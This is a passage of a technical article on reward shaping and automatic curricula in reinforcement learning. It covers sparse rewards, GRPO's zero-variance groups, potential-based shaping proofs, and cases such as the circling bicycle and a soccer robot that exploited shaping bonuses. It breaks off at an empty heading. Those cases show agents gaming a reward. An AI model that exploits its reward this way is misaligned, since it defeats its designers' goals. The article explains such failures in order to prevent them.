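# Reward shaping and automatic environment curricula in reinforcement learning

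## Why a final reward can fail to teach

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to teach programs board and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve large language models already trained on text.

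A designer can usually say what success looks like, such as a robot standing at the door or software passing its tests. But an agent that has just started learning almost never succeeds, so if it is rewarded only for success, it gets almost no reward and has almost nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. A curriculum changes the tasks on which the agent practises, and in an automatic curriculum an algorithm chooses those tasks.

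### Deep sea, a small example

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a toy problem called deep sea that is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in the top-left cell of an N-by-N grid. At every step it drops one row and moves either left or right, so an episode (one complete attempt) lasts N steps. Moving left gives a reward of 0, and moving right gives a small penalty of 0.01/N. If the agent moves right at every step, it reaches a treasure in the bottom-right corner that gives a reward of 1. The agent has two buttons, and which one means "right" varies randomly from cell to cell but stays the same between episodes, so the agent can't rely on pressing one button throughout.

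The agent's position is the *state*, the button it presses is the *action*, and the cost or treasure that follows is the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its next action; most policies give each action a probability. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

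With γ = 1, rewards keep their full value however late they arrive, and an agent that always moves right earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. With γ = 0.99 and a ten-row grid, the agent reaches the treasure on the tenth step, where it counts for 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, so the return drops to roughly 0.90. This discounting hardly matters over ten steps, but a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value.

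The *final reward* is the reward for the task the designer cares about, with no guiding rewards added. In deep sea, it includes both the treasure and the small penalties.

### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

An *optimal policy* is a policy with the highest expected return under a given reward. In deep sea, the optimal policy is to move right every time, which earns 0.99. Every other sequence of moves earns zero or less. The optimal policy depends only on the grid and the reward, not on any agent's training.

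The policy that a training run reaches depends on where the agent starts, what it tries, how the algorithm learns from those attempts, and when the computing budget runs out. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the treasure with probability 1 in 2ᴺ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rows and about 1 in a million for twenty. Until it first finds the treasure, it has experienced only small penalties for moving right, so moving left looks optimal everywhere, as *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out. *Behaviour Suite* compared three learning algorithms on grids of 10 to 50 rows, with 10,000 episodes each. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, coped with the larger grids. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) tested a variant of the problem. Every algorithm did as well as possible on a 2 × 2 grid, but two of them converged on always moving left on larger grids,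 even though the best policy was still the same. That experiment had only three runs per algorithm.

### Flat ground and false summits

Training can miss the best policy in two ways, and a little algebra on the same grid separates them. Suppose the agent moves right with the same probability p in every cell. Its expected return, without discounting, is

J(p) = pᴺ − 0.01p

where pᴺ is the chance of reaching the treasure and 0.01p the expected cost of the moves to the right.

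Drop the cost for a moment, so that J(p) = pᴺ. The treasure is now a *sparse reward*: a reward that is zero except on rare events such as completing the task. More moves to the right always help in principle. But with twenty rows and p = ½ the agent succeeds about once in a million episodes, and an agent that learns from ten thousand of them will most likely see ten thousand zeros. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) puts the limiting case bluntly: a policy that visits no rewarding state has a gradient of zero, however far it is from the best. (The gradient is the direction of change that raises the expected return fastest.)

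With the penalty for moving right restored, the slope of J is Npᴺ⁻¹ − 0.01, which for twenty rows is negative at every p below about 0.67. An agent that starts at p = ½ therefore gains by moving left more often, and keeps gaining until it never moves right. By then its return has risen from about −0.005 to 0. This policy is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it although a better policy exists. Here the better policy is always moving right, which returns 0.99. More data does not help, because even an agent that knew its expected return exactly would follow the slope toward never moving right. Simulated walkers that freeze in front of an obstacle rather than risk a fall are another example.

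The two failures often occur together. With ten rows, the slope changes sign at p ≈ 0.46, so an agent at p = ½ with perfect information would end up at the treasure. But after a few hundred real attempts, the same agent has probably never reached the treasure, and it still drifts left.

### Learning from differences between attempts

Most of the important training methods for language models are *policy-gradient* methods. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm compares the return of each attempt with a benchmark, such as the batch average. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that the actions in the better attempts become slightly more probable and the actions in the worse ones slightly less, and the new policy makes the next batch. Everything the agent learns comes from attempts that its own policy produced, so it learns little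 when rewards are rare. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) derives, as a corollary, that the gradient vanishes when a positive reward is improbable under every policy.

A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, define the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). A checking program gives a reward at the end, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

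The method that recurs in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model produces a group of G *rollouts*, a rollout being one complete attempt at the task by the model in training. Each rollout i earns a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

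Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. The full method also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in one update, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the success has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. With eight successes and eight failures, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a lone success a lot of weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that prompts with nearly all answers wrong or nearly all right get larger advantages.

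If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) finds that the gradient is then also zero, leaving aside the limit on updates and the drift penalty. The penalty doesn't help, because it can only pull the model back towards where it began. A group in which all rollouts succeed also provides no learning signal, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls both cases "zero-variance prompts".

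### The zero-reward barrier

If one rollout in 1,000 succeeds, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. This is the model's pass@16, where pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. The other 98.4% of groups give no signal, so the trainer needs about 63 groups on average to get a useful one. In a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance rises to 6.2%, but each group takes four times as many rollouts, so getting one useful group still takes about a thousand rollouts. If only one rollout in a million succeeds, it takes about a million rollouts.

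Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call the extreme case, in which every rollout fails, the *zero-reward barrier*. Reward comparisons then give no learning signal, and training stalls. A reward can also be stuck at zero because of a fault in the code that extracts the answer from the model's output. Verma (2026) lists this code among the first things to check in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs that went wrong.

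Clay and colleagues measured how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation and gave no reward for near misses. They also made copies of the models that were first trained on the quotation with ordinary supervised learning. The table gives the chance of producing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, over 10,000 samples.

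| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, after practice | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after practice | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The largest of these models learned nothing, and the two Qwen2-1.5B rows differ only in where the model started, so model size does not explain the results. In groups of 16, a success rate of 3.52% would put at least one success in 44% of groups, compared with 5% of groups at a rate of 0.31%. Each success also makes the next one more likely. This fits Qwen2-7B's learning curve, which is flat for about 40 steps and then rises rapidly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", but their table lists 10.0% for it, so it seems fairer to say that it progressed slowly.

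### Changing the reward, changing the tasks

In deep sea, one remedy changes the reward by giving the agent an extra 0.02/N for every move to the right. Each such move then brings a small net gain, so the slope of the expected return is positive everywhere and p = 0 is no longer a local maximum. The other remedy changes the tasks. The agent starts on the top-left 3 × 3 corner of the grid, with the treasure at the bottom right of that corner, where random play finds it one time in eight. Once the agent goes right reliably, the corner is enlarged to 4 × 4. If the agent has kept what it learned, only one choice is new, and it succeeds about half the time. Ten rows take a few dozen attempts this way, compared with about a thousand for random play.

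The word *shaping* comes from animal training. A trainer who wants a rat to press a lever could wait a long time for the first press, so the trainer gives food when the rat turns towards the lever, later only when it comes close, and later still only when it touches the lever. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the computational idea back through robot training in the 1990s to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning in the 1930s. The animal trainer stops rewarding the early approximations, whereas the classical computational version adds a fixed extra reward F to the final reward R, trains the agent on R + F throughout, and judges it on R alone.

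That arrangement is risky because the best policy under R + F may not be the best under R. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a version of deep sea in which the chest may hold a bomb that gives a reward of −1. If it does, the best policy under the final reward is to move left all the way, but the extra 0.02/N makes it best to go right until the last step and then turn away, collecting guiding rewards for a trip that serves no purpose. The best-known real example is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles.

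The same remedy can work very well in language-model training. Clay and colleagues trained a model on one competition mathematics problem, which it solved 3.9% of the time at the start. Reward for the correct answer alone raised this to 10.2%. With partial credit for five intermediate steps, scored by a second language model, it reached 92.2%. They gave later steps more credit because equal credit might have taught the model to complete three steps and stop. The result shows what a very good shaping reward can do, but it is weak evidence about ordinary ones because it comes from a single problem, with a hand-made list of steps and 128 test samples.

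Even so, one of their models got stuck. They had first trained it away from the right answer, 117, and it never produced that answer again, even though its average reward under partial credit rose to about 0.6. The scheme gives exactly 0.6 for all five steps without the right answer, and also for the near miss 118.

Changing the training tasks doesn't change the reward on the target task, so the best policy for that task stays the same. But the designer has to hope that practice on the other tasks transfers to it.

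Papers on both remedies tend to claim that the remedy reaches policies or solves tasks that training on the final reward alone could not. From here on, "unreachable" means "not reached in the runs tried", which is much weaker than "impossible". Prakash and Buvanesh, for example, capped their runs at 24 hours or 1,000 iterations, and gave two slower methods about five times as long. Under such limits, a success rate of one in a hundred million would look the same as zero. If Clay and colleagues had stopped training Qwen2-7B at step 30, its quotation would also have counted as unreachable. Whether training reaches a policy also depends on the algorithm. *MADE* (2021) considers a chain of states in which the agent gets a reward only if it takes the right action every time. Plain policy-gradient training needs exponentially many updates there, even with exact gradients, while a variant that favours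 unfamiliar states quickly finds the best policy.

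## Shaping that keeps the best policy: the circling bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, first to stay upright and later to ride to a goal a kilometre away.

The agent learned to balance without shaping. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes that part of the work for a Danish magazine. At every time step the agent received the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. Its only reward signal was a punishment for falling over, after which the simulation put it back at the starting point. In the first 151 attempts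 the longest ride was 7 metres. On average an agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance, and Randløv stopped the training once it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

The punishment for falling was enough because a beginner falls constantly, so the agent learned something every few metres. A reward for reaching a goal a kilometre away is sparse, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture on the theory of shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quotes their explanation that they had rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but had not punished it for moving away, so circling "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

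Suppose the agent earns a bonus of one point for every metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses no points for moving farther away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer during half of each lap and loses that distance during the other half, so each lap earns 40 points. After 25 laps the agent has collected as many bonus points as it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to collect more. With a radius of 50 metres, it matches the straight ride in ten laps.

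*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, describes the bonus as a reward for keeping balance, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm describe it as a reward for riding towards the goal. A reward for balance could also make circling attractive. Parr also tells of a robot soccer player that was rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The robot stayed at the ball and "vibrated", touching it repeatedly and never trying to score. As with the bicycle, the agent can collect the bonus, undo its progress and collect it again. Parr gives no figures, so the soccer case is an anecdote.

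### Three states and a bonus

A tiny environment reproduces the fault. From state A, the agent can only move to state B. From B, it can go back to A or on to the goal G, which gives a final reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. With only the final reward, an agent that starts at A and goes straight to G earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while an agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever earns nothing.

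Now add a bonus of 0.5 for each step forward, from A to B or from B to G. Heading for G earns 0.5 on the first step and 1.5 on the second:

0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85

Shuttling earns 0.5 on every other step:

0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

So the best policy under the combined reward never reaches the goal. Better exploration or longer training would only make the agent more likely to loop. The same problem can occur without discounting. In Klassen's example, every step gives a reward of -1, a step forward earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back add up to a reward of 1, so an agent that repeats them often enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

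The obvious repair is to charge the agent for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much to charge. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), usually a guess at how promising the state is. This is the *potential function*. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives the shaping reward

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

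on top of the final reward. In the small environment, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0. The step from A to B then earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The step from B to G earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, counting the final reward. Shuttling from A therefore brings 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 per lap, and heading for G brings 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9.

| Reward | Shuttle between A and B | Go to G |
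|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 0 | 0.90 |
| With 0.5 per forward step | 2.63 | 1.85 |
| With the potential | 0 | 0.90 |

People often explain the repair by saying that a cycle earns nothing. This is loose, and it is wrong if it means that each step in the cycle earns nothing. The two steps here earn 0.45 and −0.5. The early reward is the whole point, because it tells the agent straight away that B is a promising place. Nor is the total over a cycle always zero. A cycle of n steps that starts and ends at s has a discounted total of

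γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s)

This is zero for every state only when γ = 1, and Parr limits the claim to that case. With γ = 0.9, a lap that starts at B lowers the return by 0.095.

A cycle can even earn positive shaping reward at every step without changing the best policy. If we lower the potentials of A and B to −10 and −9.5 and leave G at 0, each step from A to B earns a shaping reward of 1.45 and each step back earns 0.5. An agent that shuttles between them forever collects a discounted total of 10, but heading for G now earns 10.9. The best policy stays the same because the potential adds 10 to both policies, and looping earns no more from the shaping than any other policy does.

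### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that if the shaping reward has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then adding it to the final reward does not change which policies are optimal. This holds in every environment and for every potential Φ, even a poorly chosen one. They also proved that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment where adding it produces optimal policies that are not optimal under the final reward alone.

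The first direction follows from adding up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted total over the first n steps is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms in s₂ cancel in the same way, and so on down the line, until only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

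If the potential is bounded in size by a constant C, the first term is at most γⁿC in size and shrinks to zero as n grows, so the whole series adds up to −Φ(s₀). If the episode ends instead, the total is the same as long as the final state has potential zero. The next section discusses why this condition matters.

This total depends only on where the agent started, so shaping changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best still falls 0.01 short. Klassen points out that this result is stronger than preserving only the optimal policy, because near-optimal policies also keep their rank and training seldom finds an exactly optimal one.

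The same fact holds for single decisions. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q\*(s', a')]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s') inside the average and take it away again within the maximum:

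Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in the place of Q\*. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal values under shaping are

Q\*'(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted number is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action remains the best by the same margin. In state B, for instance, going to G is worth 1 and going back to A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With the potential, these values become 0.5 and 0.31, which are still 0.19 apart.

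The converse is easy to over-read. It does not mean that every other shaping reward is harmful, only that none is safe everywhere. Take a bonus that depends on the button rather than the state: two buttons lead from the same cell to the same next cell, and the designer adds 0.5 for the left one. This does no harm if the left button is the better choice anyway. But someone can build an environment in which the right button has a final reward 0.2 higher, and there the bonus turns a deficit of 0.2 into a lead of 0.3. The bonus for moving right in deep sea behaves in the same way, since it is harmless when the chest holds treasure and misleading when it holds a bomb. Ng and colleagues state the limit themselves: other changes to the reward may produce worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also safe everywhere,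 but it gives no guidance.)

### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for any Φ. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V\*(s), the expected return from s under an optimal policy. With Φ = V\*, the shaped value of an action becomes Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for every other.

In the three-state environment, V\*(A) = 0.9 and V\*(B) = 1. The step from A to B then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the step from B to G earns 1 − 1 = 0. The step back from B to A earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, which is exactly how much the detour reduces the long-run return. Because the agent receives the full penalty for a mistake immediately, always taking the step with the highest expected immediate reward is now optimal. Parr notes that value iteration, a method that computes values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, finishes in a single round if it starts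 from zero with this potential.

A designer who knew V\* would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate of V\*. Ng and colleagues tried two kinds of estimate on grid worlds, and Klassen describes this work in some detail.

The simpler task has the start and the goal in opposite corners of a square grid. Every step costs 1, there is no discounting, and an attempted move works with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Random slips help as often as they hurt, at least away from the walls, so an agent that tries to approach the goal gains about 0.8 cells per step. A cell at distance d is then about d/0.8 steps from the goal, which suggests the potential

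Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8

where d counts horizontal plus vertical cells. On a ten-by-ten grid, for example, the start has d = 18 and a potential of −22.5. Each cell gained raises the potential by 1.25, so a successful step towards the goal earns 0.25 in all, and a step away costs 2.25. An attempted step towards the goal earns zero on average, just as it would with the ideal potential. Ng and colleagues also ran the experiment with half of Φ₀, a deliberately poorer estimate, which makes the same attempted step cost 0.5 on average instead of 1 without shaping.

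The other task adds four numbered flags, which the agent has to pick up in order before it goes to the goal. The state therefore includes the number of flags collected so far. Here the potential ignores the agent's position and counts subgoals:

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

The journey has five legs, of which the agent has completed n, and t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 reflects the guess that the agent is halfway along the current leg. If t is 40, the potential begins at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent can't collect that increase twice, because it can't put a flag back. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned one and with no shaping.

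Distance and subgoal potentials of this sort can bring "substantial reductions in learning time", according to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. That is believable on these grids, but they are easy cases for the method because the designers knew where the goal was, how often moves slipped and in which order the flags came, and could use all of it to estimate V\* well. The theorem guarantees that any potential preserves the best policy, but the speed of learning depends on how well the potential estimates V\*.

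### Shaping as a head start

Four years later Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping does something very ordinary. His proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, one for each state and action. Each entry Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s', the algorithm computes an error

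δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

and moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way by which it was wrong, adding αδ for some learning rate α.

Compare two learners. The shaped learner begins with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but its table begins at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), so that it has a head start. Suppose that they go through the same sequence of moves, and write D(s, a) for the total change in an entry since the beginning. At the outset D is zero in both tables. If D has been the same in both up to some point, then the shaped learner's next error is

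r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

and the error of the learner with the head start is

r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

Φ(s') is the same for every action, so we can take it out of the maximum as γΦ(s'), and the two expressions are equal. The entries therefore change by the same amount, so D stays equal in both tables after this update and, by induction, after every later one.

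The match can be checked by hand with α = 0.5 and the potential from before. Let Q₀ be zero and let the agent step from A to B. The shaped learner's error is 0.45, all from the shaping reward. The other learner gets no shaping reward but starts with a value of 0.5 for B, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Both learners raise their value for A to 0.225. If the agent then steps back to A, both errors are −0.2975.

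The tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that picks actions by the differences between Q-values will make the same choices with either table. Wiewiora lists the usual rules of this kind: always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for an occasional random choice, and the softmax rule, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. The result extends to Sarsa, the family of algorithms that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle, and to eligibility traces, which pass credit back to earlier actions. For an agent with a table, Wiewiora advises starting the Q-values at the potential and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping may still help when there are too many states for a table, because the designer can use any function of the state as a potential, even one that the agent's own representation is too coarse to store. The discussion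 of progress rewards for language-model agents covers how potentials affect policy-gradient methods.

The equivalence also shows how a potential can harm learning, since starting values strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal. Wiewiora, citing earlier analysis, says that starting values below the true optimum can make the search for a first success exponentially long, while in a deterministic environment values above it keep the search polynomial in the number of states and actions.

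In deep sea, if every cell has a potential of 1 and the end of the episode has a potential of 0, then with γ = 1 the shaping reward is zero on every move except the last, where it is −1 wherever the agent ends up. This is equivalent to starting with a value estimate of 1 for every untried action. An agent that always chooses the higher-valued action then keeps trying new ones, because the ones it has tried have turned out to be worth less than 1, and its search time no longer doubles with each extra row. If the cells instead have a potential of −1, the last move earns an extra 1, and the agent learns as if every untried action were worth −1. The same agent then repeats almost any route it happens to take first. Moving right all the way is optimal under both potentials, as the theorem guarantees, but only the potential of 1 helps the agent find that policy.

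Parr accepts that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but adds that the damage is limited because the optimal policy does not change. This is true for an agent with unlimited time. When computing time is limited, a potential that makes the optimal policy too hard to find may be no better in practice than a bonus that changes which policy is optimal.

### All the changes that keep the best policies

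A designer who knows the environment can change the reward in far more ways than potential-based shaping allows and still keep the same optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes every such change for a given finite environment with γ below 1. The paper arrives at this result by studying which rewards cannot be distinguished by observing optimal behaviour.

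Let R₁ be the old reward and R₂ the new one. They have the same set of optimal policies exactly when it is possible to give each state a number Ψ(s) such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. The condition is less mysterious than it looks. It forces Ψ to satisfy the Bellman equation for R₂, so Ψ is the new optimal value function, and the actions that attain it are the new optimal actions. The designer may choose any values Ψ for the states, must make the old best actions attain them exactly, and may make every other action worse by any amount at all. Potential-based shaping is the special case Ψ = V\* − Φ. Doubling every reward corresponds to Ψ = 2V\*.

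Many plain bonuses pass this test. In the three-state environment, if the bonus for a forward step is reduced from 0.5 to 0.2, shuttling earns 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, and heading for G earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, so the agent goes to the goal. No potential with Φ(G) = 0 produces this bonus, but it is harmless, and Ψ(A) = 1.28 and Ψ(B) = 1.2 satisfy the condition. Shuttling earns more than heading for G only when the bonus is above about 0.27.

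But that threshold holds only for this environment and discount factor. With γ = 0.99, shuttling with a bonus of 0.2 earns about 10, while heading for G earns about 1.4, and the safe limit on the bonus falls to roughly 0.02. Parr's remark that balancing the sizes of the rewards is "tricky in practice" seems, if anything, too mild. Checking Skalse and colleagues' condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would hardly need to shape the reward. A potential is attractive because it is safe without this knowledge.

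The wider class also guarantees less. With the bonus of 0.2, going on from B to G is worth 1.2 and going back is worth 0.9 × 1.28 = 1.152, so the better action leads by only 0.048, down from 0.19. An agent that always takes the best action will behave the same, but one that chooses by softmax will turn back more often. Skalse and colleagues show that only two kinds of change, alone or in combination, keep a softmax policy over the optimal values exactly the same: potential-based shaping, and shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. They also suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the best ones, because practical algorithms often stop short of the optimum.

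Shifting reward between outcomes works only while their probabilities stay the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the designer adds 1 to the reward for one outcome and subtracts 1 from the other, so the average change is zero. If the agent then moves from a simulator to a real machine on which the first outcome occurs 90% of the time, the same change adds 0.8 to the action's expected reward, which could easily make a poor action look like the best one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities differ between the two environments, a change that was harmless in the first can give actions any expected reward in the second. The guarantee for potential-based shaping still holds when the probabilities change, because the cancellation along a path does not depend on how likely the path is.

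## Shaping that changes the best policy: faulty advice and exploration bonuses

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends because the last term in the sum of shaping rewards, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero as n grows. But when an episode stops after n steps, that term stays in the return, and the agent can raise it by choosing where to stop.

Suppose that γ = 1 and the start has a potential of 0. One route leads to a goal with a reward of 1 and a potential of 0. Another leads to a dead end with no reward, but the designer has given it a potential of 2 because it is close to the goal. The shaped return is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for the route to the goal and 0 + 2 − 0 = 2 for the route to the dead end, so the best policy under the shaped reward never reaches the goal.

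Grześ (2017) fixed this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. The two routes now return 1 and 0. The agent may still collect guiding rewards on its way to the dead end, but the last step cancels them.

The potential has to be zero only when the episode ends, so a state can have a potential of 2 when the agent passes through it and 0 when the episode ends there. Training programs often cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) say in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential has to be zero at that point too. Bahrpeyma notes that a potential learned by a neural network isn't guaranteed to be zero at the end of an episode unless the programmer forces it to be.

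### Scale and offset

Setting terminal potentials to zero keeps policies in the right order, but it can make an untrained agent undervalue the last step to the goal. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If a state next to the goal has a potential of 2, moving from it to the goal gives a shaped reward of 1 − 2 = −1, so an agent whose Q-values start at zero lowers its estimate of that step. For such tasks, Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend potentials between 0 and 1 when Q-values start at zero.

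Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential does not change the best policy either, yet it can decide whether training succeeds. Q-learning's first update raises an entry only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting value. Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to each non-terminal potential, which adds b to the reward for every step except the last. If r is the usual reward per step, they recommend

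b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

so that the potential alone decides whether the first update raises or lowers an entry. They tested this on a grid world with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at the goal, and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. In each case only the recommended shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

The shift can also hurt learning. When every step in the same grid world has a reward of −1 and Q-values start at zero, the recommended shift lowers all non-terminal potentials by 20. An ordinary step then has a net reward of zero, but the last step of an episode earns an extra 20 wherever it happens. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a cell where the time limit had once ended an episode and did not find the goal within the budget, even though going to the goal was still the best policy.

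Müller and Kudenko saw a similar pattern with neural networks and γ = 0.99, where a shift of 1 adds 100 to the last step. That shift gave the most reliable learning in Mountain Car, where an episode ends early only if the car reaches the hilltop. In Cart Pole, an episode ends early only if the agent drops the pole or leaves the track, and every positive shift they tried kept performance close to zero.

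### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agent learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that this is safe if the shaping reward at step t has the form

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

The potential added when the agent enters a state must be the same one subtracted on the next step. Suppose that γ = 1 and that two states, A and B, swap potentials after every move, so that the agent's current state always has a potential of 0 and the other has 1. If the program uses the potentials from before the swap for both ends of a move, the agent earns 1 for going from A to B and another 1 for going back, and it can repeat this indefinitely. If the program instead uses the potential from after the swap for the state the agent enters, both moves earn 0.

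The theorem also requires potentials that stay within fixed bounds, or a potential of zero at the end of each episode. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing potential is not equivalent to a different set of starting Q-values.

Many algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves from which the agent learns repeatedly. If the potential is fixed, the stored shaping rewards never go out of date. With a changing potential, the program can easily break the pairing between the arrival and departure terms. Suppose γ = 1 and both ends of a move had a potential of 1 when the agent made it, so the shaping reward was 0. By the time of replay, all potentials have risen to 5. If the program recomputes only the arrival term, the move's shaping reward becomes 4.

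Bahrpeyma describes two consistent alternatives. The program can store both original potentials, which preserves the reward as the agent received it but fills the buffer with rewards based on many different potentials. It can also recompute both ends with the current potential, which amounts to ordinary fixed shaping until the potential changes again. Either way, the targets for the agent's value estimates keep changing, and the 2012 theorem does not establish whether the estimates converge. Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares the two alternatives.

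Many programs rescale rewards with running statistics, which raises a different problem. If the divisor changes between steps, a state's potential is divided by one number when the agent arrives and another when it leaves, so the two terms no longer cancel. Subtracting an average is riskier still, because Müller and Kudenko point out that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes end. In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, the average reward is −1. Subtracting it makes every reward 0, so the agent has no reason to hurry to the exit.

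### Advice that becomes a bonus

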